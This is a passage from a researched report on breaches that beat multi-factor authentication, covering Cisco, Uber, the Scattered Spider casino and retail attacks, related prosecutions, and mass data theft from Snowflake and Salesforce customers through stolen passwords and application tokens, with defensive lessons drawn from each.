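At Cisco, which makes networking equipment, an employee had saved their work password in the Chrome browser, which synchronised it to their personal Google account. The attacker got the password by taking over that account. According to the company's security researchers, Cisco Talos (2022), the attacker then combined approval requests with phone calls. Over several days, callers with various accents claimed to represent support organisations that the employee trusted, and the employee eventually accepted a request.

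After that approval, the attacker registered several new devices as second factors and no longer needed the employee to approve logins. They connected to Cisco's internal network, took over several servers used for remote working, and eventually gained privileged access to the domain controllers, which store a Windows network's accounts and check its passwords. Cisco became aware of the break-in on 24 May 2022. Its security team received an alert when the attacker used administrator rights to log in to multiple systems.

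Cisco Talos confirmed that the attacker stole the contents of an employee's folder on the storage service Box, which it described as not sensitive, and employees' authentication data from the domain controllers. The authentication data was potentially much more useful because it normally includes password hashes. Cisco reset passwords across the company. For weeks afterwards the attacker tried to get back in, mainly by targeting people who might have changed only one character of their old password. Cisco found no evidence that the attacker had reached its product development or code-signing systems, so other criminals apparently did not gain the kind of tool they got from Nvidia.

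The attacker emailed Cisco's executives a screenshot of the stolen folder's file list but made no specific threat or demand. Cisco Talos judged with moderate to high confidence that the attacker was an initial access broker (someone who breaks into networks to sell the access) with ties to Lapsus$, the Yanluowang ransomware group and UNC2447, a Russia-linked extortion group. This may explain why nobody encrypted anything, although no sale was visible before Cisco removed the attacker. Computer Weekly (2022) reported that Yanluowang had named Cisco on its leak site by 10 August.

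An attacker got into Uber's systems through a contractor's account in September 2022. Uber's *Security update* (2022) says that the attacker had probably bought the contractor's password on the dark web after malware copied it from a personal device. Each time the attacker tried to log in, the contractor received an approval request, and after repeated attempts the contractor accepted one. ITPro's *CISA urges organizations to adopt passwordless security in LAPSUS$ report* instead says that an employee texted a password to somebody posing as IT staff. Uber's account is more reliable because it is first-hand, and it does not mention such a text.

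From the contractor's account, the attacker got into several employees' accounts and gained elevated permissions in tools including Slack and Google's office software. KPMG's *Lessons to learn from the Uber security breach* (2022) attributes this to administrators' credentials stored in scripts in a shared network folder. Screenshots the attacker released showed Uber's Amazon and Google cloud services, its single sign-on service and a portal for responding to security incidents. The screenshots prove that the attacker could open these systems, but not that the attacker copied anything from them.

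Uber found that the attacker had downloaded some Slack messages and accessed information in a tool for managing invoices. It saw no sign of access to the systems that run its apps or to the databases that hold trip histories and card details. The attacker also opened the dashboard where outside researchers report security flaws to Uber. Unfixed flaws listed there could have given the attacker another way in, but Uber said it had fixed every flaw the attacker could see.

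The attacker then announced the break-in on a company-wide Slack channel and made some internal sites display a graphic image. This suggests the same desire for attention that led Lapsus$ to lose its access at Microsoft. Uber blamed Lapsus$ within days. Insurance Journal's *Lapsus$ Hacker Targeted Uber, Revolut, Grand Theft Auto Maker, London Jury Finds* (2023) reports that the jury found Arion Kurtaj responsible and that Uber put its loss at about $2.8 million. It also reports that Uber temporarily shut down "the entire application", but Uber said its public services kept running and that it took only internal tools offline.

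### Which second factors hold

Companies that used app-based or token-based MFA were especially resilient, the Board found, as were those that quickly detected odd behaviour on an account. Cisco and Uber both relied on approval requests, however, so the first finding needs some qualification. Apps are an improvement on texted codes, but they differ a good deal among themselves. The table combines the Board's ranking of login methods with the attacks described above:

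| Second factor | SIM swap | Repeated approval requests | Page that relays the login | Help-desk reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text or phone call | Fails | Does not apply | Fails | Fails |
| Code generated by an app | Holds | Does not apply | Fails | Fails |
| One-tap approval in an app | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Approval with number matching | Holds | Mostly holds | Fails | Fails |
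| FIDO2 key | Holds | Does not apply | Holds | Fails |

With number matching, the employee has to type a number from the login screen into the app. An employee who did not start the login cannot see the number, so they can't accept a request just to stop the interruptions. An attacker could still phone the employee and read the number out.

FIDO2 keys stop more of these attacks than any other method in the table. Major browsers, operating systems and smartphones already supported the standard in 2023, and the US government required its agencies to adopt phishing-resistant login. But the Board found that many organisations still struggled to fit stronger methods into their daily work, and that the types of MFA in general use were not good enough against these attackers. In May 2025, Cisco Talos' *On the Radar* noted that attackers were getting past MFA with pages that relay the login. This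 suggests that many companies were still using codes or approvals, since such pages do not work against properly configured keys.

Requiring keys for only some users or applications may also give less protection than it seems to. Cloudflare required every employee to use them for every application. A company that exempts contractors or a few old applications leaves attackers a way in, and the attackers at Uber used a contractor's account.

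Security keys protect the login but not necessarily the session that follows. After a successful login, the browser stores a small file called a cookie so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every page. Malware called an infostealer can copy the cookie, which lets the attacker continue the session without a password or key. The Board cited the security company Recorded Future, which saw a 600% year-on-year increase in 2022 in infostealer-stolen credentials for sale. The Board suggested that online services could replace these cookies automatically, perhaps every hour, and supported proposals to tie them to one device. Some victims shortened their sessions after an attack, and one began checking for Slack sessions reused on another machine.

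Rapid detection can limit the damage when a login check fails. Cisco and Uber both noticed their intruders through existing monitoring, although Cisco removed its intruder only after they had reached the company's domain controllers. Employees can also help if they have an easy way to report login requests they did not make. Most reports will be false alarms, as more than 90% are at Cloudflare, but the company encourages them anyway. It also did not reprimand the three employees who had entered their passwords. An employee who fears punishment might hide the mistake, which would give the attacker more time.

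### Phone carriers, help desks and lost keys

The Board wanted carriers to treat a SIM change as a sensitive transaction. Customers should be able to lock their numbers, and the lock should also apply to the carrier's support staff and contractors. If someone requests a change without good identification, the carrier should warn the account holder and wait up to 24 hours. The employee making the change should have to confirm it with a hardware key or a fingerprint, which would stop an attacker who has stolen only that employee's password. The Board also asked US regulators to collect figures on fraudulent swaps and to penalise carriers with lax controls.

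These measures would make things harder for some honest customers, such as a traveller who has lost a phone and urgently needs the number back, or somebody fleeing an abusive partner who may have no identity documents. Stricter checks would not stop every bribed employee, though a lock that shop staff cannot override would help. Companies can act without waiting for the carriers by no longer texting codes to employees, as one victim in the Board's review did worldwide. SIM swapping has continued since Lapsus$. After two Scattered Spider members were sentenced for an attack on London's transport authority, an FBI official quoted by the National Crime Agency said the group had repeatedly relied on SIM swaps.

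Help desks face the same conflict between security and convenience. One victim started checking employees' identities by video before resetting a second factor. Help desks can also call the employee back on the number in the company's records, but this fails if the attacker has already taken over that number with a SIM swap. The Board also recommended a fresh check with a phishing-resistant factor before each sensitive action, such as opening a customer's record or gaining administrator rights. With that check in place, an attacker who tricked a support worker into revealing a password still couldn't use the worker's tools.

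Phone calls still work. In July 2025, three years after the calls about approval requests, an attacker deceived a Cisco representative by phone and exported basic profile information from a customer database hosted by another company. The suspected attacker later made further claims, but Cisco (2025) found no evidence that they had taken anything more. Attackers have also used phone calls to steal Salesforce data from many other companies.

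Attackers often don't need the AI tools that can now imitate a particular person's voice. The callers who targeted Cisco in 2022 had several accents and claimed to be from support organisations, so they did not have to sound like anyone the employee knew. Help-desk staff at a large company have rarely heard the voice of the employee a caller claims to be. Voice cloning is more useful against someone who knows the voice, such as an assistant who takes instructions from a manager by phone. Software that imitates faces on live calls is a more direct problem for help desks, because it weakens the video check.

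Account recovery is the hardest part to secure, because employees will always lose keys and phones. If a company requires a hardware key at login but replaces a lost one after a few security questions, an attacker only has to answer the questions. Cisco's attacker exploited a related weakness by registering new devices after a single approval. A company can issue each employee a spare key in advance, require an existing key before anyone adds a new device, and ask people who have lost both keys to come to an office. These measures are slow and expensive for a company with remote staff or outsourced support, but it could apply the strictest rules only to administrators and others with access to the most valuable systems.

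## Scattered Spider and the Com, from casinos to retailers

Less than a year after the break-in at Uber, attackers got into two casino companies, Caesars Entertainment and MGM Resorts, by deceiving support staff. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *2023 Year in Review* noted that the techniques resembled those in its Lapsus$ report, published eight days before the intruders entered Caesars' network. Investigators attribute both attacks to Scattered Spider, a set of crews that grew out of the Com.

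The Com has no leader or membership list. Its members, mostly young English speakers, meet in chat channels on services such as Telegram and Discord and in communities around online games. Someone who wants to attack a company can look there for people with skills they lack, such as making convincing phone calls, building fake login pages or carrying out SIM swaps. A crew can still depend heavily on one organiser. CyberScoop's *Scottish man pleads guilty to attack spree that created Scattered Spider’s notoriety* quotes a researcher who called Tyler Buchanan, from Dundee, "the glue that held this gang together".

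Two members, Thalha Jubair and Owen Flowers, were teenagers when they broke into the systems of Transport for London (TfL) in 2024. During the attack they exchanged Telegram messages and worked in a shared online workspace, and Flowers recorded videos of Jubair moving through TfL's systems. A London court heard that both were loners who spent most of their time online unsupervised, according to The Chiswick Calendar's *Teenagers who hacked TfL causing millions of pounds of damage jailed*. Jubair's lawyers said others had groomed him into the gang, as Sawyer (2026) reported in *Jail for ‘Oliver Twist’ hacker*. Defence lawyers have a reason to say this, but it is plausible in a network with so many minors.

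### Why one group has so many names

US prosecutors list four names for the group, each from a different security firm: Scattered Spider (CrowdStrike), Octo Tempest (Microsoft), UNC3944 (Mandiant) and 0ktapus (Group-IB). Okta used a fifth, Scatter Swine, for the phishing campaign that hit Twilio in 2022. A summary by the privacy association IAPP (2024), citing the Wall Street Journal, attributes the MGM attack to "Star Fraud", a sixth name.

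Each firm groups the incidents it sees at its own customers by shared tools, web addresses or habits, rather than starting from a list of people. It usually cannot inspect a rival's evidence, so it keeps its own name for each group and decides for itself which incidents belong there. This works reasonably well for a stable gang. When crews regroup for every job, firms can end up giving one hacker's work two names, or putting two hackers who have never met under the same name.

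Totals for "the group" are therefore hard to interpret. The US Department of Justice's *United Kingdom National Charged in Connection with Multiple Cyber Attacks*, its September 2025 statement on Jubair, counts about 120 intrusions since May 2022, at least 47 US victims and more than $115 million in ransoms. One passage attributes these to Scattered Spider and another to "Jubair and his associates", which could be a much smaller group. In Britain, the Crown Prosecution Service's *Cyberhackers who targeted TfL jailed for more than five years each* says investigators believed the group was responsible for hundreds of attacks between 2022 and 2025. It also says only that Jubair and Flowers "claimed at various points" to be members, whereas the National Crime Agency calls them leading members.

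The $115 million is an allegation, but the FBI has evidence for part of it. The FBI traced payments, stolen data and hacking tools to servers registered to Jubair, according to The Record, a news site owned by Recorded Future. Agents seized about $36 million in cryptocurrency from one of the servers in July 2024. Prosecutors say Jubair moved another $8.4 million out of reach during the seizure.

### Caesars paid and MGM did not

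In its *Form 8-K* (2023), a notice to investors, Caesars said that attackers got in by deceiving an outsourced IT support vendor, then copied Caesars' loyalty-programme database. The copied records included driving-licence or Social Security numbers for many members. According to a notice published by the Office of the Maine Attorney General, the attackers first gained access on 18 August 2023 and began copying data on about 23 August. Caesars established on 7 September that they had the database.

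Caesars did not mention a payment in its notice to investors. It said it had "taken steps to ensure that the stolen data is deleted" but could not guarantee this. SiliconANGLE (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the attackers had demanded $30 million and received about half. 404 Media's *How the FBI Tracked, and Froze, Millions Sent to Criminals* describes a court document, unsealed later, that puts the ransom at $15 million. According to the document, the FBI froze much of the money when the hackers apparently tried to convert it into other cryptocurrencies.

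The attack on MGM became public in the second week of September. The company shut down many of its own systems to contain it, which disrupted its hotels and casinos for days. The attackers moved through the network for several days before sending a ransom note, and by then MGM was already rebuilding. Its chief executive, Bill Hornbuckle, chose not to reply. Insurance Journal's *MGM Hackers Waited for Days Before Issuing Their Ransom Demands* (2023) reports that he played down any heroism in the refusal and said he didn't reply because the demand came so late. The Nevada Independent's *Hornbuckle* (2023), reporting on an appearance the same day, says the company never considered paying.

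The figures below come mainly from the companies' filings. The demands and the Caesars ransom come from the press reports and the court document.

| | Caesars | MGM |
|---|---|---|
| Reported demand | $30 million | $30 million |
| Ransom paid | $15 million, much of it later frozen | None |
| Effect on operations | No disruption to customers | Occupancy of 88% in September, against 93% a year earlier |
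| Cost given to investors | No total | About $100 million in lost earnings, plus less than $10 million in one-off expenses |
| Customer data taken | Loyalty database, with many licence or Social Security numbers | Contact details, birth dates and licence numbers from before March 2019; some Social Security and passport numbers |
| Expected effect on annual results | Not material | Not material |

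MGM Resorts International (2023) measured its loss in earnings before interest, tax, depreciation, amortisation and rent. It expected its insurance to cover the cost, and the Las Vegas Review-Journal later reported that insurers had paid most of it. MGM also agreed to a $45 million class-action settlement, which Insurance Journal notes also covers a separate breach in 2019. Caesars paid the attackers, but its customers still brought a similar case against it.

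Most of MGM's loss of more than $100 million came from the shutdown, which began before the attackers had named a price, so comparing that loss with a $15 million ransom overstates what MGM could have saved by paying. Paying several days later might have given MGM a decryption key, but it would not have recovered the bookings already lost, and the company would still have had to check and rebuild its systems. Caesars' filing describes only copied data, so the company had no outage to end. Caesars did receive a promise to delete the data. Paying early may also have stopped the attackers from encrypting its systems, but public records don't show whether it did.

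### What the crews and the ransomware services gave each other

The Russian partner in the casino attacks was apparently ALPHV, also called BlackCat. Cybersecurity Dive reports that security researchers suspect the crew were affiliates of ALPHV's ransomware service.

Such a partnership gave the crew ransomware, a leak site and the service's reputation. A company is more likely to take a demand seriously from a service known for publishing its victims' files than from a few teenagers it has never heard of. The Russian operators got people who could phone an American help desk and sound like an employee, and a share of the ransoms those people brought in from very large companies.

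The English-speaking affiliates face a greater risk of arrest than the operators in Russia, who are mostly out of reach of Western police, because the affiliates live in countries that will arrest or extradite them. Crews could also change services. After ALPHV shut down in March 2024, attackers with the same methods could take their access to another service. By the spring of 2025, British retailers were dealing with DragonForce, a service that let affiliates run attacks under their own brands with its ransomware and servers.

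### Marks and Spencer and the retail attacks of 2025

The retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) disclosed an attack in April 2025. It stopped taking online orders for about six weeks and later confirmed that the attackers had stolen customers' personal data. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee in July that the intruders had impersonated somebody to get in and that a third party was involved. He said M&S believed DragonForce was behind the attack, and he declined to say whether M&S had paid a ransom.

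Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian outsourcing company, ran M&S's help desk. It has said that the attackers did not compromise any of its systems or users. They could still have got in through the help desk, because an attacker who persuades a support worker to reset an employee's login does not have to break into the support company. A retailer that outsources its help desk depends on another company's employees to check callers' identities, however well it trains its own staff. Caesars had described a similar weakness two years before the attack on M&S.

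In May 2025, M&S told investors that it expected to lose about £300 million in operating profit that year, before insurance and cost savings. It later reported £100 million in insurance income. The £300 million estimate is around four times MGM's, although the companies used different measures of profit. M&S lost a sales channel for weeks, whereas most of MGM's disruption occurred in September.

Attackers used the same method in a US case on about 12 May 2025. They phoned the help desk of a luxury jewellery retailer from Google Voice numbers, posed as employees and asked for new passwords and for new phones to be registered for multi-factor authentication. According to the FBI complaint quoted in The Record's *Teen suspect in Scattered Spider hacks is extradited to US*, they took over three accounts in two to three hours. Two of these belonged to IT administrators with access to more powerful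 accounts. The attackers then installed ngrok, a legitimate tool for connecting to computers behind a firewall, to keep their access to the retailer's data centre.

They copied data and demanded about $8 million. The retailer's security staff removed them from the network, and the company did not pay. According to the US Department of Justice's *Alleged Member of Criminal Cyber Hacking Group “Scattered Spider” Arrested in Finland*, it still lost at least $2 million. M&S lost many times more, probably in large part because the attackers got further before anyone stopped them.

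British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 in July 2025 over the attacks on M&S, the Co-op and Harrods. The National Crime Agency did not name them, but *UK Arrests Four in 'Scattered Spider' Ransom Group* (Krebs, 2025) cited unnamed sources who said Flowers was one of the four. The court that sentenced him and Jubair a year later heard that their gang had targeted M&S, the Co-op and Jaguar, but neither man's convictions cover an attack on a retailer. The evidence linking Scattered Spider to M&S is therefore the method, the arrests and what was said in court, and it is weaker than the evidence linking the group to TfL.

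### Arrests, pleas and sentences

Prosecutors have secured most of their convictions in two cases. The older case concerns the text-message phishing campaign that reached Twilio and Cloudflare in 2022. In November 2024, US prosecutors in California charged five men with stealing employees' logins and using company data to find and steal from cryptocurrency holders. Buchanan admitted that the scheme ran from September 2021 to April 2023, hit at least a dozen companies and took at least $8 million. By his sentencing, the figure had risen to more than $11.6 million (Martin, 2026, *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme*).

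The other case is the attack on Transport for London (TfL), which began when attackers deceived the help desk, according to Computer Weekly's *Scattered Spider hackers sentenced over TfL attack*. The attack disabled 148 systems, and all 27,000 employees had to go to an office to reset their passwords. Trains and buses kept running, but the two attackers had discussed "nuking" access to the network in their chats. TfL disconnected its own systems before they could do so. Prosecutors put the cost at £29 million. Sawyer gives £39 million, possibly by confusing it with the dollar figure.

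| Defendant | Convicted or accused of | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Noah Urban | Phishing and cryptocurrency theft | 10 years; $13 million in restitution |
| Tyler Buchanan | Phishing and cryptocurrency theft | Six years |
| Ahmed Elbadawy | Phishing and cryptocurrency theft | 45 months |
| Evans Osiebo | Phishing and cryptocurrency theft | 45 months |
| Joel Evans | Phishing and cryptocurrency theft | Two years |
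| Thalha Jubair | Attack on TfL | Five and a half years; US charges outstanding |
| Owen Flowers | Attacks on TfL and two US healthcare providers | Five and a half years |
| Peter Stokes | Accused of attacks including the jewellery retailer | Extradited from Finland to Chicago; no verdict |

The sums were large for people of this age. Prosecutors sought the forfeiture of about $17.6 million in cryptocurrency, luxury vehicles, jewellery and designer bags from Elbadawy (Kapko, 2026, *Early Scattered Spider member pleads guilty to cybercrime spree*). The TfL attackers seem to have had mixed motives. The judge found that "selfish bravado" had partly driven them (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026), which recalls Lapsus$'s desire for attention.

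None of the seven convictions is for the attacks on MGM or Caesars. Martin says the charges against the five men in California included the MGM attack, but the conspiracy Buchanan admitted ended five months before it. Police arrested a British 17-year-old in a joint investigation with the FBI of the MGM attack, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Jubair's US charges cover the period of both casino attacks and carry up to 95 years in prison. *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial* (Krebs, 2026) noted that US authorities still wanted him.

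### Did the arrests reduce attacks?

The National Crime Agency says its action against Jubair and Flowers "effectively halted" the group's criminal activity, and cites Microsoft's assessment that the arrests had materially weakened the group. Both men were arrested at home on 16 September 2025, and the US complaint against Jubair describes activity up to that month. SecurityWeek's *Two Scattered Spider Hackers Sentenced to Jail in UK* (2026) found no newly announced attacks in the months before July 2026.

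Earlier police action had much less effect. The FBI seized Jubair's server in July 2024, and he attacked TfL about a month later. Police arrested Flowers on 6 September 2024 and found him in the middle of an attack on the two American healthcare providers. They released him on bail, and he broke the conditions twice in 2025. Prosecutors charged the five men in California in November 2024, and the retail attacks followed the next spring. US prosecutors also allege that Jubair took part in a scheme to get into the federal courts' network in January 2025.

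Hackers using the name Scattered Spider kept claiming attacks into the first months of 2026, after the arrests that supposedly halted the group. The National Crime Agency says other criminals may be using the damaged brand. That may be right, but it makes it hard to test whether the arrests halted the group, since any later attack can be blamed on imitators. Fewer attacks claimed under the name would also be weak evidence of fewer attackers, because members can work under another name. Some people linked to Scattered Spider had already joined forces with the data thieves of ShinyHunters.

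The arrests probably removed some unusually capable organisers and reduced attacks under this name for a while. There is less reason to think that they made companies safer from the method, which is tricking staff. That was still the most common way attackers got in among Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, three quarters after Jubair and Flowers were caught. The courts also move more slowly than the crews. Buchanan was sentenced in November 2026 for crimes that ended in April 2023, and a teenager who joined the Com in between would have seen few consequences for people like him.

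British police want a quicker tool, the proposed Cyber Crime Risk Order, which would let courts limit a person's use of devices and online services. One of Flowers's arrests was for breaking bail conditions on how he used his devices, which suggests that such limits would need close supervision.

### Technology firms among the victims

The network's best-established attacks on technology firms were part of the 2022 phishing campaign. The US Department of Justice's *British National Pleads Guilty to Hacking into Companies* describes the victims and intended victims by type, including technology companies, telecoms and cloud communications providers, IT suppliers and games companies, but does not name them. Martin names Twilio, Coinbase, Mailchimp and LastPass, but the same passage contains the doubtful claim about MGM, so the list needs support from another source.

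The evidence is good for Twilio. Buchanan admitted sending employees hundreds of texts that appeared to come from their own company or its IT supplier, which matches what Twilio reported. He also helped run the Telegram channel that received the stolen passwords, which fits the fake page that Cloudflare analysed. The evidence is weaker for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the email-marketing company Mailchimp and the password manager LastPass, because it depends more on press reports and on how researchers grouped similar attacks. It is weaker still for an "online-communication platform" that Stokes allegedly entered in March 2023, when he was 15 or 16. The complaint does not name the company, and no court has tested the allegation.

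Prosecutors do not identify any AI developer or chip maker as a victim in their statements, but they refer to "technology companies," a broad category that could include one. Some of the California victims lost intellectual property and confidential work, the kind of theft an AI company would fear most. But the money prosecutors describe in that case came from individuals' cryptocurrency accounts, which the attackers found using stolen company data. In describing Buchanan's plea, prosecutors do not mention any attempt to sell the intellectual property or demand a ransom for it.

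## Mass data theft from Snowflake and Salesforce customers, 2024 to 2026

The attackers in the casino and retail cases broke into one company at a time. From 2024, others stole data from hundreds of companies through a few cloud services that the companies shared. Snowflake rents out storage and computing for very large databases. Salesforce runs the software in which sales and support staff keep their customer records. Each customer of these services has a separate area, called an instance, and controls who can enter it. The thieves entered customers' instances with passwords or permissions that the service accepted as genuine, and investigators found no sign that they had broken into either service itself.

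Most of these thefts are associated with the name ShinyHunters, in use since about 2019. *Gotta Breach 'Em All! The Journey Of ShinyHunters*, a history by the French security company Sekoia and the insurer Beazley's security arm, finds that each year the group attacked whatever was easiest to exploit on a large scale. The group started with exposed cloud storage and stolen GitHub tokens, and later moved to Snowflake accounts, applications connected to Salesforce, and a flaw in Oracle's PeopleSoft software.

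### Old passwords at Snowflake's customers

In the spring of 2024, attackers logged in to Snowflake customers' databases with passwords that infostealer malware had copied from infected computers, some as early as 2020. The security company Mandiant, which investigated for Snowflake, found that about 80% of the accounts the attackers used had already appeared in collections of stolen passwords. The customers had not set up multi-factor authentication on these accounts, changed the passwords, or restricted logins to their own networks. Some of the infected computers belonged to contractors, who also used them for games and pirated software. A contractor may work for several companies, so one infected computer could give attackers access to several companies' databases.

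Mandiant and Snowflake warned roughly 165 organisations that they might be affected. Snowflake said that nobody had breached its platform, and Mandiant's findings support that. But Snowflake had made it easy for customers to leave accounts exposed, because users had to turn on multi-factor authentication themselves and administrators had no simple way to require it for everyone. Snowflake gave administrators a simple way to do so in July 2024 and later made multi-factor authentication the default for new customers.

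The thieves took records of calls and texts by nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers, mostly from six months of 2022. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, but not the content of the calls or texts. Someone using the ShinyHunters name offered the records of 560 million Ticketmaster customers for $500,000. Ticketmaster's owner later confirmed a theft, but not the number of customers. Pure Storage, which makes data-storage equipment, lost some customers' company names, email addresses and software versions, but said nothing in the stolen data would let anyone into a customer's systems.

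Wired reported that AT&T paid about $370,000 to have its records deleted. A US indictment unsealed in November 2024 accuses two men of extorting at least 36 bitcoin, then worth about $2.5 million, from at least three victims. Those victims are a very small share of the 165 potentially exposed Snowflake customers, but prosecutors list only the payments they expect to prove, and many of the 165 may never have received a demand.

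### A phone call and an approved application

In May 2025, callers began tricking employees into connecting a malicious application to their company's Salesforce instance, according to Krebs on Security's *Meet Rey, the Admin of ‘Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters’* (2025). The caller typically posed as IT support, directed the employee to Salesforce's own page for connecting applications and read out a short code. When the employee entered the code, Salesforce connected an altered copy of Data Loader, a genuine program for copying records in bulk. The attackers could then use this copy to export any records the employee had permission to see.

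A hardware key would not have helped, because the employee had already logged in and was on the real website, not a fake one.

Google's researchers counted about 20 affected organisations in June 2025. In August, Google disclosed that the callers had also got into one of its own Salesforce instances, which held contact details and sales notes for small and medium-sized businesses. Google soon cut off the access and described the stolen data as basic and largely public. It said the thieves did not reach payment details or the data in its advertising products, and it denied later reports that it had warned all Gmail users to secure their accounts. A sales database would not normally contain source code or AI models, and Google mentioned neither in its account of the theft. Cisco and the business-software company Workday reported similar thefts that summer but did not name the database supplier.

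The demands often came months after the theft. In October 2025, the group opened a leak site and used it to threaten about three dozen companies, including Toyota, FedEx, Disney/Hulu and UPS. It offered to settle with each company separately or with Salesforce on behalf of them all. A single payment from Salesforce would have spared the group dozens of negotiations, and Salesforce had its reputation to protect even though the data belonged to its customers. Salesforce refused to pay, and the group published files from six of the companies. The only reported payment from this campaign was four bitcoin, about $400,000, which the news site BleepingComputer said came from a company it did not name.

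### Tokens stolen from connected products

When an employee connects an application to Salesforce, the employee approves a list of things the application may do, and Salesforce issues the application an access token instead of giving it the employee's password. Salesforce usually also issues a refresh token, which the application can exchange for new access tokens without asking for approval again. For each request, Salesforce checks that the token is valid and what it permits, but does not normally check who is using it.

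Applications copy data at night or every few minutes, when nobody is there to touch a hardware key or type a code, so the token gives them the employee's permission without a second factor. A company can require the strongest available login from all its staff and still lose its records to someone who steals a token from a supplier. Changing the employee's password may not help, since the token can stay valid until somebody cancels it.

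Drift, a chatbot that companies put on their websites, held many such tokens because it passed the details of potential buyers to its customers' Salesforce instances. Attackers had access to the GitHub account of Drift's owner, Salesloft, between March and June 2025. They then reached Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. Between 8 and 18 August they used them to copy data from the Salesforce instances of more than 700 organisations, according to Google.

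Many of the victims were security companies, including Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks, Proofpoint and Tenable. The attackers copied contact details and support records, then searched them for passwords, cloud access keys and Snowflake credentials, which customers often paste into support requests. They took the text of customer support cases from Cloudflare, whose hardware keys had stopped the phishing attack three years earlier. Cloudflare found 104 tokens for its own services in the stolen text, replaced them all, and saw no sign that anyone had used them.

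Drift could also connect to email. Google found that the attackers had read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace email accounts. Only accounts linked to Drift were exposed, and the attackers could not use the tokens to reach other accounts at the same company.

Okta had also connected Drift to its Salesforce instance, but it had restricted the token to a list of approved network addresses. The attackers tried the token from an unapproved address and failed. The token was valid and only the address check stopped them, which is good evidence that this restriction works.

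Gainsight, which sells software for managing relationships with existing customers, was the next supplier to lose tokens. In November 2025, Salesforce cancelled the tokens of all Gainsight's applications. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, quotes Salesforce's assessment that the attackers may have reached some customers' data "through the app's connection" and had not exploited any flaw in Salesforce's platform. ShinyHunters claimed to have entered 285 more Salesforce instances this way. Google said more than 200 may have been affected, while Gainsight said it knew of only a handful of customers whose data had been taken. ShinyHunters also named several technology and security firms as victims, including CrowdStrike, which said the incident had not affected it.

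Gainsight had been a victim of the Drift theft, and ShinyHunters said it used secrets from that theft to break into Gainsight. Nobody has independently confirmed this, but it is plausible given what the Drift attackers were searching for. If true, tokens stolen from one chatbot exposed a second supplier's customers three months later.

Huntress, another security company, reports similar attacks in 2026. Attackers reportedly used tokens stolen from Anodot, a data-monitoring service, to copy data from large cloud databases, and then tried to extort Snowflake, Rockstar Games and Canvas, a platform for schools and universities. A second factor at login, which would probably have stopped the Snowflake thefts of 2024, would not have stopped these attacks.

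| | Snowflake passwords, 2024 | Salesforce phone calls, 2025 | Drift tokens, August 2025 | Gainsight tokens, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | About 165 possibly affected | About 20 by June; three dozen later threatened | More than 700 | More than 200 instances possibly affected |
| Technology and security firms | Pure Storage | Google; probably Cisco and Workday | Cloudflare, Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks, Proofpoint, Tenable | Several named by the group; at least one denial |
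| Data taken | Customer databases, call and text records | Contact details, sales notes, customer records | Contact details, support cases and the credentials in them | Salesforce records; extent disputed |
| Known payments | About $2.5 million from at least three victims, according to prosecutors | One of about $400,000, according to press reports | None identified | None identified |

The counts are not strictly comparable, because the Snowflake figure covers companies that received a warning and one company can have several Salesforce instances. It is also uncertain whether one group carried out all the attacks in the table. Google tracked the Drift attackers separately from the callers and said at the time that it had seen no compelling evidence of a link, although ShinyHunters later claimed responsibility for both campaigns.

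Besides restricting network addresses, a company can limit what each application can read. A chatbot that only adds new contacts doesn't need to export every support case. The company can also make tokens expire quickly and revoke those for products it no longer uses. Many companies would first have to find out which applications their staff have connected, because an ordinary employee could often approve one without telling the security team.

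### OpenAI's data at Mixpanel

OpenAI lost data through a supplier in November 2025. It used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to track how people used the website for its API, which lets developers build OpenAI's models into their own software. On 8 November, Mixpanel discovered that attackers were sending its staff phishing texts. According to OpenAI, an attacker exported data the next day, including information about API users.

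The export contained names, email addresses, approximate locations, account identifiers, and details of users' browsers and operating systems. It did not include passwords, API keys, payment details, or anything users had sent to the models or received from them. The attacker did not get into OpenAI's own systems, so the breach gave no access to its models. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned users about phishing. Attackers could use a list of people who manage API accounts to trick them into giving up their keys.

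Neither OpenAI nor Mixpanel reported that OpenAI had paid a ransom. In December, Pornhub received an extortion demand in ShinyHunters' name over user data from Mixpanel. Mixpanel said it had found no indication that this data came from the November breach, so the demand is only weak evidence that ShinyHunters also took OpenAI's data.

### The alliance and its money

By the second half of 2025, people behind several of these thefts were calling themselves Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters. Krebs on Security describes the group as a merger of Scattered Spider, Lapsus$ and ShinyHunters. According to Cato Networks (2026), a network-security company, ShinyHunters contributed a well-known name, Scattered Spider its skill at deceiving staff, and Lapsus$ its aggressive tactics. Büyükkaya (2025) judged in *ShinyHunters Calling* that ShinyHunters very likely relied on Scattered Spider and other members of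 the Com to make the phone calls.

The alliance also tried to recruit insiders. In November 2025 it offered employees of large companies a share of the ransom in return for access. Around the same time, news broke that CrowdStrike had fired an employee for allegedly sharing screenshots of its internal systems with the hackers.

In January 2026, Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026) described how the attacks had expanded. The callers now sent employees to fake login pages with their company's branding, stole their single sign-on logins and registered the attackers' devices for multi-factor authentication. This gave the attackers access to many of the company's cloud applications, whereas the malicious Data Loader had reached only Salesforce.

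The FBI gave the first official estimate of the proceeds when it announced an arrest in September 2026. The FBI's Brett Leatherman said the suspect and co-conspirators had allegedly breached more than 140 organisations "since last year" and taken at least $70 million (quoted in Lynch, *Dutch National Police arrest member of group*, 2026). *Feds Suspect Ransom Negotiator Ran ShinyHunters Extortion Site* (Krebs on Security, 2026) gives the same sum as the total for 2026 alone. Leatherman's statement is the better source, so the $70 million probably covers 2025 and 2026.

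That works out at about $500,000 for each organisation breached. Among Coveware's clients who had lost data but not access to their systems, only 15% paid. At that rate, each payer would have paid more than $3 million on average. The few known payments are much smaller, so either a higher share of victims paid or some large payments remain secret. The total is an allegation, and the FBI has not published the cases behind it.

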